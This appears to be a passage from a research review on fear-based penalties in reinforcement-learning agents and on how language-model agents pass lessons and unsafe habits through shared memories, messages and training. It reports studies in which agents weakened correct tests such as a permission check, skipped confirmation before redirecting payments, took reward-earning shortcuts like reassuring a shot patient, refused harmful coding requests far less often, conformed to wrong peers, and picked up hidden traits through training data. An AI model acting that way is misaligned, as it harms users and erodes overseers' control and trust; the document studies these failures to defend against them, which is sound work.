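| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.42 | 142.16 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 107.95 | 133.80 |

With a threshold of 0.60, agents in the 2026 experiment survived 22% longer than agents without a penalty, a statistically significant difference despite the small number of runs. Removing the task reward made little difference (139.96 steps), so the internal penalty must account for the improvement.

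Agents with the older penalty, which used single images and no threshold, died much sooner than agents with no fear. Their penalties averaged about 0.49 per step in both years. If the largest possible penalty was 1, that is roughly what a network would give if it could not tell danger from safety. At that rate, an agent loses about 74 points by surviving all 150 steps and about 5 by dying after ten. Reaching the object earns at most 1 point, about what the agent loses in two steps. The agents therefore scored highest by walking into the street as soon as possible.

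A theorem by Lipton and colleagues helps explain the difference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in feared situations, the fear penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε per step. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. But if the penalty applies everywhere, ε equals 1 and the bound rises to 0.5 per step, which is too loose to be useful.

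The group blames the older method's failure on its lack of a threshold. That is plausible, but the newer method also replaced single images with sequences. To separate the effects of the two changes, the group would have to test single images with a threshold and sequences without one.

Survival is also easy to achieve in Sidewalk. An agent that turned on the spot for 150 steps would never enter the street and would beat every method in the table on survival. The agents' task rewards suggest that they learned little about reaching the goal. The best average in 2025 was 0.001, or about one success per thousand episodes, since each success earns at least 0.8. A method that started from ready-made optimal policies averaged 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues nevertheless described their agent in 2025 as able to solve such environments. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the agent does not solve the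 task.

### The puzzle of the low threshold

The group's explanation of the 2026 threshold results doesn't fit its formula. Agents with a threshold of 0.25 did not survive significantly longer than agents without a penalty, which the group attributes to the penalty coming too rarely to affect them. The group also reports that a threshold of 0.95 triggered penalties at nearly every step early in training.

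The formula implies the opposite. Any probability above 0.95 is also above 0.25, so if two agents have the same memory and behave the same way, the one with the lower threshold must receive at least as many penalties as the other. Sanchez and colleagues likewise wrote in 2025 that a low threshold punishes anything resembling the demonstrations, while a high one punishes only close matches.

The measurements are also puzzling. Early in training, agents with a threshold of 0.95 received total penalties of about 60 to 95 per episode, while those with lower thresholds received almost none. None of the agents had learned much by then, so differences in behaviour are unlikely to explain the gap.

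The memories may have differed. In the 0.95 group, one or two of the five runs failed badly and the others succeeded, which could happen if a few networks had learned to classify everything as dangerous. The program may also have applied the threshold differently from the published formula. The researchers could test these explanations by running one frozen memory on the same recorded observations at all three thresholds and counting the penalties. Until then, the results are good evidence that some versions of the method work better than others, but weak evidence that 0.60 is the right threshold.

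### A car that survives but earns less

The group also tested the method in CarRacing, a driving game where the agent earns points for each new piece of track it reaches. They limited the car's view and ended the run, without a penalty, whenever the car touched the grass. Positive demonstrations showed the car driving in the centre of the track, and negative ones showed it turning towards the grass. For each kind of demonstration, the table gives the result at the threshold that produced the longest runs.

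| Demonstrations | Steps survived | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.27 | 4.66 |
| Single images, no threshold | 24.38 | 2.93 |
| Positive | 88.45 | 1.36 |
| Negative | 24.79 | 2.83 |
| Positive and negative | 78.67 | 1.09 |

Cars that had seen positive demonstrations survived 2.7 times as long but earned 71% less from the task. The group argues that the cars did what the demonstrations had taught them, since driving in the centre is safer but makes the path along each piece of track longer. However, reward per step fell to about a ninth, and driving in the centre is very unlikely to make the path nine times as long.

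Some of the fall may come from CarRacing's scoring, which normally deducts 0.1 points per step. If the published totals include that deduction, the cars with positive demonstrations drove at about half the speed of the others but got slightly further, covering about 10 points' worth of track compared with about 8.

In either case, the cars may have survived longer without learning much from the demonstrations. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that receive a reward for behaving like an expert, as judged by a trained classifier. If that reward is always positive, it rewards the agent for staying alive, whatever the classifier has learned. The agent can collect it by looping or making tiny movements near places the expert visited. If the reward is always negative, the agent does better to end the episode early.

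In CarRacing, the positive demonstrations added an average bonus of about 0.53 per step, so a car that stayed alive for 50 more steps would gain about 26 points. Cars without demonstrations earned less than 5 points on the whole task. A simple control would give other cars a constant bonus of 0.53 per step and no demonstrations. If those cars survived about as long as the cars with demonstrations, the demonstrations would have added nothing to survival.

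*DERAIL* (2020), a set of simple tests for learning algorithms, includes one for this problem. An agent can either move back and forth between two places until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step earns 1 point in one version and loses 1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards staying alive does well in the first version and badly in the second, and one biased towards ending early does the opposite. Sidewalk and the modified CarRacing measure success by survival, so they can't expose a bias towards staying alive.

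Negative demonstrations are closer than positive ones to learning about a danger from someone else, but they did not help in CarRacing. Agents that had seen them survived 18 to 25 steps, compared with 33 for agents that had seen no demonstrations. Adding them to positive demonstrations also shortened the average run at every threshold.

The group concludes that avoidance is the wrong lesson for a task in which the car has to stay on the track. But the hazard was the grass, and the demonstrations showed cars turning towards it, so a method that taught agents to avoid what had killed the demonstrator should have helped these cars. It may have failed because grass is in view almost everywhere on a narrow track, which could make ordinary driving look like the start of an accident. The penalties would then make short runs attractive, as they did in Sidewalk without a threshold. The cars with the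 largest average penalty, about 0.30 per step, did have the shortest runs, but driving near the grass would also lead to both more penalties and earlier crashes.

### A fear that cannot fade

The agent cannot unlearn a fear, because the program freezes the memory before the agent starts to act. If a street closed to traffic and became safe, the network would still classify crossing it as dangerous and penalise every crossing, even after the agent had crossed many times unharmed.

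The group acknowledges this limitation but expects the task reward to outweigh the fear eventually. That would happen only if the reward were larger than the penalty. In the earlier example, the shortcut earned 0.6 and brought a penalty of 0.9. The agent therefore gets −0.3 on every trip, however many it makes, and keeps learning that the shortcut isn't worth taking.

This lasting penalty resembles the one that best explained people's bias against snakes in Lindström's experiments, but people can lose a fear through extinction.

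A frozen memory does prevent the agent from forgetting a real danger. The program could keep this advantage and still allow extinction by leaving the memory unchanged but reducing the weight of a stored example after each safe encounter. If each encounter reduced the weight by 10%, the penalty of 0.9 would fall below the shortcut's reward of 0.6 after four safe trips. The agent would still need deliberate checks or peers' reports to collect those safe encounters, and it would need far more than four if the danger was real but rare.

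### The comparison with anxiety

Sanchez and colleagues compare agents with a low threshold to people with generalised anxiety disorder, who worry excessively about many things. They draw on the theory that anxious people store irrelevant features of a threat and then react to harmless things that share them. According to the formula, a low threshold should have a similar effect because the agent reacts to weaker resemblances.

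The agents didn't clearly behave this way. In both papers, agents with a threshold of 0.25 survived for less time than agents with a threshold of 0.60. In the 2025 paper, they also reached the object more consistently, even though the researchers describe a low threshold as making agents too fearful to find it.

The link between anxiety and extending fears to similar things is also fairly weak in people. *Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value* describes meta-analyses in which people with anxiety disorders did this modestly but consistently more than others. Stegmann, Reutter and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Considerations in Assessing Fear Generalization as a Predictor of Anxiety*, found no relationship between several measures of this tendency and anxious traits in two samples of 1,175 and 256 healthy people. The measures were sensitive to noise, so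 they may have missed a weak relationship.

A person might also fear something similar to a known threat for at least two reasons. They might mistake it for the threat, or they might see the difference but expect the same outcome. Verra, Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 140 people. Participants learned that one flower-like shape was sometimes followed by a scream, then rated how likely a scream was after rounder and spikier shapes. The researchers adjusted the shapes for each person so that neighbouring ones were equally hard to tell apart. More anxious people generalised more strongly. This was best explained by the second process, in which they carried the bad value over to shapes they could tell apart from the original.

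The agent's threshold sets only how strong a resemblance must be to trigger a penalty. It doesn't correspond to either process, because lowering it doesn't make the memory worse at telling situations apart or change the value the memory attaches to them. A closer model of the people in this experiment would separate recognizing a danger from passing its value on to similar situations, and vary each independently.

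### What a test with several peers would need

Researchers prepared the demonstrations used in 2025 and 2026. No second agent was learning, and no demonstrator was mistaken or dishonest. A real test would need agents that learn side by side and pass on the sequences that led to their accidents. Each agent would have to transmit its sequence before it died, for example through a continuous video link, and something other than the missing reward would have to mark the sequence as ending in death. A monitor could do this by detecting that the agent had stopped transmitting, although it would sometimes mislabel a radio failure as a death.

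The memory would also have to accept new examples during training. The network currently learns all its demonstrations before the agent starts acting, so a later warning would have no effect until someone retrained the network.

An agent with several peers would need a rule for combining their warnings. Suppose three peers have trust weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and all send examples that match the agent's situation with a probability of 0.8. Adding their weighted warnings gives a penalty of 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 1.2, compared with 0.72 from the most trusted peer alone. That would be reasonable if each peer had seen a different accident, but if all three had sent the same recording, the agent would count one death three times. A weighted average would keep the penalty at 0.8 however many copies arrived. Sanchez and colleagues mention averaging frightening and reassuring reports from peers,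 but they did not test it.

The trust weights would have to vary with results, as they do in Peer Learning. Some peers should raise false alarms, some should miss real hazards, and at least one should benefit from keeping the others away from a good place. The task should also offer enough reward to make risks worth taking, because otherwise the trust weights would barely affect the agents' behaviour.

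The most informative comparison would be with agents that receive the same demonstrations with shuffled labels, so that safe sequences are as likely as dangerous ones to carry a penalty. If agents with the correct labels lived no longer than these, the warnings would not be protecting them. Other agents could receive a constant bonus for staying alive, or a penalty whenever they died. The experimenters could also remove one hazard halfway through to see whether the agents returned to the place, and add a harmless lookalike to see whether they avoided it.

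Experimenters running such a test should count deaths and completed tasks across the whole group from the first step of training, including the deaths of the agents that supplied the warnings. Average survival would be a poor measure of success, because an agent that never moved would score well on it.

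## Language-model agents that pass on lessons and unsafe habits, 2024 to 2026

The agents on the simulated sidewalk needed a specially trained network to recognise a danger from recorded examples. A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to take actions with tools such as a web browser, can read a warning written as a sentence. Such agents can easily pass on large numbers of lessons, but they also pass on mistakes and bad habits in the same ways.

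### Three routes between agents

One agent can pass its experience to another in a message. The receiving model reads the message along with its task and acts differently as a result. Its weights don't change, so it loses the lesson when the conversation ends.

A shared memory lasts longer. After each task, a program stores a record of what the agent did, or a short lesson that a model drew from it. When another agent starts a task, the program searches for entries from similar tasks and adds the closest matches to the agent's instructions, still without changing the weights.

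Developers can also train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which changes the student's weights. The student learns to produce text like the teacher's and no longer needs the examples.

Learning from messages and memories only resembles reinforcement learning, because outcomes affect later behaviour through text that a model reads, not through prediction errors that correct a value estimate. Training on another model's outputs is usually imitation, because the student model learns to match the examples regardless of the reward they earned. Training counts as reinforcement learning when the model makes its own attempts and a reward determines which become more likely.

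### Lessons from failures

Many early memory systems stored only successes. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also stores lessons from failures. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. The program then extracts strategies from successes and pitfalls from failures, and saves each lesson with a title and a one-sentence description.

The researchers tested agents on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. Agents using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of them without a memory and 48.8% with one. Memory raised the success rates of agents using two other models by 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 39.0% without a memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from failures too. There were fewer than 190 shopping tasks, so the lessons from failures added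 only about six completed tasks.

Adding records of failed attempts did not help every kind of memory. When Ouyang and colleagues added them to an older system that stores routines from successful attempts, its success rate fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. An agent may copy a failed attempt unless the entry includes an explanation of what went wrong.

The judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% produced similar results. Accuracy may matter more in tasks where a false lesson can cause an accident than in shopping tasks, where it wastes a few clicks.

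### Memories that several agents share

Agents in those tests learned from their own past, but Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested whether agents that serve different users can learn from each other. They divided web tasks among 20 simulated users so that each agent was tested on a website that was new to it but familiar to another user's agent. With Qwen 3.6-27B, agents got 36.9% of steps right without a memory, 43.1% with their own experience and 47.2% with shared experience. Three other models gained between 2.4 and 3.8 points from sharing.

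Sharing helped because it gave agents knowledge they lacked. When the researchers redistributed the tasks so that agents already had experience of almost every website, the gain disappeared (−0.1 points). A warning should likewise be most useful to an agent that has never encountered the hazard.

Shared memories also did more damage than an agent's own when their contents were poor. Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, which contain more mistakes. Success fell by 5.9 points for agents with shared memories and by 1.5 points for agents with only their own. The shared entries usually came from the website in the task, while the agents' own came from other sites. An entry that closely matches the task probably has more influence, whether it is right or wrong.

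In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), communities of up to 90 agents built a shared memory without human help. The agents worked on telecom customer-service tasks, wrote down what they learned and reviewed each other's entries. An entry normally needed ten endorsements before every agent could use it without checking it. Agents with no experience then attempted 24 unfamiliar tasks twice each. With the memory from the largest community, the average completion score rose from 0.65 to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.79 to 0.89 for Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 already scored 0.96 without a memory and did not clearly improve.

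These experiments counted completed tasks, not accidents, but there is some evidence that careful habits carry over too. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents lessons from other kinds of coding task and examined the cases where the lessons turned a failure into a success. It attributes most of the gains to general working habits, such as making small changes, writing tests and anticipating tool failures, and only 5.5% to specific programming strategies. Because this analysis covered only successes, it can't show how often a borrowed habit caused a failure.

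### Flawed cases and flawed rules

Agents tend to copy the stored cases they retrieve, including any mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that answered questions about hospital records, planned routes for a car and identified attacks on a computer network. Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored cases. The table shows each agent's success rate under four rules for adding new cases.

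| Cases added to the memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving every case was worse than saving none, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. If that output was wrong, the agent often repeated the error, which the program then saved as another case.

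Better checking made a large difference here but hardly any in *ReasoningBank*, possibly because Xiong's agents retrieved whole cases and copied them closely, whereas Ouyang's retrieved general advice.

General rules can also spread errors through a cycle that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call error reproduction. A faulty rule leads an agent to make a mistake, and the program stores a record of the task. Later, a model draws lessons from that record and writes the faulty rule again. Deleting the original rule does not end the cycle, because the records it influenced remain.

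Wang and colleagues tried keeping only the records. When a task needs guidance, their program writes it from the records and discards it afterward. A simple bandit learner chooses how to use the records based on the rewards each approach earned in similar tasks, so this part of the system does use reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested three models on three sets of tasks. Their method had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task set. Storing rules alongside the records also did worse than storing records alone in seven of the nine. The researchers found links between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with error reproduction but does not prove that it caused the difference. Stored rules can also be useful, since *ReasoningBank* did better than a memory of raw records.

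### Unsafe habits learned from success

An agent's memory can make it less safe even if every entry describes a successful task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent do three rounds of ordinary software repairs and write down strategies, then asked it for harmful code. It refused 54.4% of requests when it had the strategies, compared with 99.4% without them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

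The strategies came from repairing software, so they presumably encouraged the agent to finish the job. A useful control would be an equally long text about something else, because any long set of instructions might weaken refusals.

Shao and colleagues also gave agents histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent had often done well by reassuring people, so it suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcuts tempting, so this rate is not an estimate of how often agents take them in ordinary use.

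*MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a related pattern, in which agents underestimate a risk because their memories contain only the occasions when taking it turned out well. The simulated observers that saw only the survivors of a dangerous choice made the same mistake. Systems designed to save only successful tasks create this problem.

Sharing memories within a group has no consistent effect on its safety. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared groups with private and shared memories on six combinations of layout and task. Giving agents more information improved safety in one combination, worsened it in two and had no effect in three. With shared memory, one measure of harmful behaviour rose from 35% to 45% in groups using a Llama model and fell from 3% to 1% in groups using GPT-5.4. This may be because models with strong safety training use the shared information to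 recognise harm, while those with weaker safety training use it to carry out the harm.

### Lessons applied in the wrong place

A lesson that is true where an agent learned it can be false elsewhere. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without asking. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions.

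In new sessions, the researchers gave agents simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing where a large payment would go. Without notes, agents took an unsafe action less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.7. The chores all involved coding, but the notes had about as much effect on tasks from everyday life.

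Part of the problem was how the notes were written. An automated judge rated 93% of them as broader than what the user had said, often because "don't ask me about this" had become "don't ask". But agents also misapplied accurate transcripts of the original conversations, which raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%. Recording exactly when a lesson applies may therefore help, but it will not always be enough.

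Lessons can also lead agents to weaken safeguards. In another of the experiments, agents correctly updated outdated software tests. Their notes on those updates later led them to weaken correct tests that had caught a real fault, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights.

Agents made the opposite error when users asked for stricter feedback and said they had suffered because someone had not pointed out their mistakes. The agents recorded this in their notes and then reported flaws in arguments that had none. Opus 4.7 reported nonexistent flaws about 1% of the time without notes and 60% with them.

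All these notes came from the agent that later used them. An agent that reads another agent's note is even less likely to know what the user meant.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) points out that such effects are hard to study over long periods, because changes in the tasks can increase unsafe behaviour in agents with or without memories. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both kinds of agent the same tasks.

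### Why safe behaviour may not carry over

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) studied a different weakness of training on safe examples by comparing students of safe and unsafe teachers. Both teachers did the task, but only the safe one took precautions. The researchers measured each student's imitation error, or how far its outputs were from its teacher's.

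In a drone simulation, students learned from either a safe teacher, which avoided dangerous areas, or an unsafe one. Both groups copied their teacher closely on the targets they had trained on, but on new targets the error was 144.7 with the safe teacher and 24.8 with the unsafe one. The researchers also trained a small language model to enter customer data on a website. Its error rose from 16.5 on familiar tasks to 25.9 on new ones with the safe teacher, but only from 15.8 to 16.9 with the unsafe teacher.

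Suppose a drone has to reach a target behind a tower. Moving the target one metre to the left would change the drone's direction only slightly if it ignored the tower, but avoiding the tower may now require it to pass on the left instead of the right. A student that has seen only a few targets could easily choose the wrong side.

Slutzky and colleagues made this precise for a simple control system. For a function f that gives the best behaviour for each task, they compared the largest possible value of

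|f(task 1) − f(task 2)| / |task 1 − task 2|

with and without a safety requirement. Mathematicians call this the Lipschitz constant, and a function with a larger one is generally harder to learn from examples. The researchers proved that under certain conditions, safety can make it larger by any factor. The theorem does not guarantee an increase in every system, although their simulations always showed one.

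These results seem to conflict with those of Liang and colleagues, whose agents applied lessons too broadly. But those agents carried over a blanket rule, such as "don't ask" or "be critical", which takes no account of the new task. Safe behaviour often depends on the details of the task, so a lesson like "check before you change a payment" may transfer to a new setting better than a long list of demonstrations. Neither study tested this directly.

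### Agreeing with wrong peers

Exchanging messages adds another problem, because models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, had models answer 3,299 multiple-choice questions both alone and after six other agents had answered. They counted how often a model missed a question it had answered correctly alone. The rates below are averages for the largest version of each of five models.

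| What the peers did | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong answer | 23.5% |
| Answered earlier questions correctly, then gave a wrong answer | 31.3% |
| Answered earlier questions wrongly, then gave the correct answer | 47.2% |

Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from a peer with a good record, as one would expect if they learn whom to trust. The last result is more surprising, because the models rejected correct answers they would have given themselves. If warnings work the same way, a peer that has raised false alarms could make an agent less likely to act on a danger it had already recognised. Distrust may explain the rejected answers, but a conversation full of wrong answers may also simply lead a model to produce another one.

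The models in that study are now old, but newer ones conform too. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six recent models to fill in missing words in sentences. Each model answered the same question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that others had all chosen the word it picked less often.

When one other participant used a word that the model sometimes produced unprompted, the model's use of that word rose by 22 points on average. With ten participants, it rose by 49. When the model had never produced the word, ten participants raised its use by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favourite, and by 0 if it was very different in meaning. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference.

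Several words could fit each sentence, so agreeing was not always a mistake. If the pattern holds for warnings, though, agents would resist absurd false alarms but accept plausible ones. They might also ignore a true warning about a hazard unlike any they had come across.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training can pass on traits that no reader would find in the data, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that they told a teacher model it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats, and the student sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and a smaller open model, and another team later found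 it in a Gemma model.

The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is. It attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, an efficient training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If that is right, other training methods may not pass on traits this way. OpenAI does not publish the details of its training service, so outsiders can't easily check this for the models in which the effect was most reliable.

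The same route that passes on a harmless fondness for cats could in principle pass on a habit of ignoring warnings. Checking the training data for unsafe content would not reveal the habit, because the data contains only numbers.

Models can also become less safe when they train on tasks they create themselves. Shao and colleagues tested several such models, including some trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems the models had created. All were less safe after training, and safety declined gradually in two that the researchers tracked during the process. Any agent that later learned from such a model's outputs might also become less safe.

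### When a habit spreads

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows what determines whether a habit spreads. Suppose that at each step, c other agents read what an agent with the habit has written, and each adopts the habit with probability β. Agents with the habit lose it through correction at a rate μ, so they keep it for 1/μ steps on average. While the habit is still rare, each agent that has it passes it on to

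cβ/μ

others before losing it. The habit spreads if this ratio is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

With c = 4, β = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, each agent with the habit passes it to 1.2 others per step for two steps, so the ratio is 2.4. If agents mix at random and can pick up the habit again after losing it, the share of the group with the habit eventually settles at 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58%. If agents become less trusting and β falls to 0.075, the ratio is 0.6 and the habit disappears.

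However, β also determines how fast true warnings spread. Suppose agents lose true warnings at a rate of 0.1, because they forget them or a checker removes them by mistake. The table compares four policies, all with c = 4.

| Policy | β | Removal rate, false content | Removal rate, true warnings | Ratio, false content | Ratio, true warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 12 |
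| Lower trust | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Faster correction of false content | 0.3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Faster removal of everything | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Lower trust stops the false content, but it also slows true warnings, and agents that have not yet heard a warning can still run into the hazard. In a group of 1,000 agents, a true warning that starts with one agent reaches half the group after about 6 steps at the starting level of trust and about 38 steps at the lower level. With lower trust, the warning levels off at 67% of the group instead of 92%.

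Correcting false content four times as fast stops it just as well without slowing the warnings. But this works only if checkers can tell true from false, because if they remove both equally fast, the warnings die out too.

Real groups differ from the model in ways that mostly help a habit spread. A shared memory can have many readers, so a habit can spread even when β is small. If 100 agents read an entry at each step and each adopts it with a probability of 1%, the ratio is 100 × 0.01/0.5 = 2. Correcting an agent also does not remove what it has already written, and in the cycle that Wang and colleagues describe, even a deleted rule can come back.

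The model also has a constant β, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that β depends on how plausible the content is and how many others repeat it. A plausible mistake that several agents already share would therefore spread faster than the model predicts.

When the ratio is above 1, the number of agents that have the habit at the start hardly matters. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, describes research with a similar result. Biased judgements in stored records spread to later agents that used the same memory, and no share of biased records was low enough to be safe.

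### Where a lesson came from

A group has to find every copy of false content to correct it quickly. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that records where each entry came from, which version is current and who may read it. If a lesson turns out to be false, the service can use these records to withdraw the entries that agents derived from it. The records also show when ten warnings all come from one accident, so that an agent doesn't count them as ten accidents.

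An entry can also include the evidence for its lesson. The system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) saves the decisions behind each lesson, what happened next, and when the lesson does and does not apply. An agent that reads the entry can then judge whether its own situation is similar.

Other systems are stricter about what they save. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) adds a lesson to its memory only if official feedback has confirmed a failure and the lesson would be useful in other tasks. A rule like this preserves records of accidents. Hu and colleagues instead filtered agents' attempts by success, which is sensible for web browsing but would discard most records of harm.

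*LiSA* (2026) deals with feedback that is sometimes wrong. It applies a broad safety rule only if a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy is high enough. Suppose a rule has been right in all three of its tests. With no prior opinion about its accuracy, one can be 95% confident only that it is right more than 47% of the time. After 30 correct results out of 30, that figure rises to 91%, and the rule can then be applied broadly.

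### Independent confirmation and varied models

Suppose ten agents review each lesson, and each has a 30% chance of approving a false one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten approve it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is still 30%. Jiang and colleagues confirmed in simulations that correlated errors raise the risk, and they recommend drawing reviewers from different models and users.

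Their own communities each used a single family of models, so the experiment did not test that advice. People can also plant harmful entries in a shared memory, though the community approved none of the 12 that Jiang and colleagues tried.

The researchers acknowledge that an approved lesson can still be false. A reviewer that has only read a warning can check whether it sounds reasonable, but not whether the hazard exists, so one report from an agent that has inspected the place is better evidence than ten such approvals.

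*MemCollab* (2026) found that a model can benefit less from a memory written by a different model than from lessons drawn from its own experience. It addresses this by comparing how different models handled the same task and building the shared memory from the comparison. A group could also use different models as reviewers while each agent continued to read lessons written for its own model.

### When to delete a warning

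Deleting old entries from an agent's memory limits how long a false lesson can spread. Xiong and colleagues first removed cases that agents had rarely retrieved. With strict checking, this shrank the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 cases to 302 with no loss of accuracy. They also removed cases that had led to poor results, which raised the hospital agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a less reliable language model judged the results, the same method lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

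Deleting entries that agents rarely use can remove warnings about the worst hazards, which may also be the rarest. Suppose a hazard comes up once in 1,000 tasks on average, and a program deletes any entry that no agent has used in the last 500 tasks. After any 500 tasks, there is a 61% chance that the hazard has not come up and the program will delete the warning.

If agents kept every warning forever, they would go on avoiding things that were no longer dangerous. A program could instead set a date to check each warning, and delete it only after a sensor, a simulator or a careful test showed that the hazard was gone. Agents with no safe way to check would have to keep the warning, even if they rarely used it.
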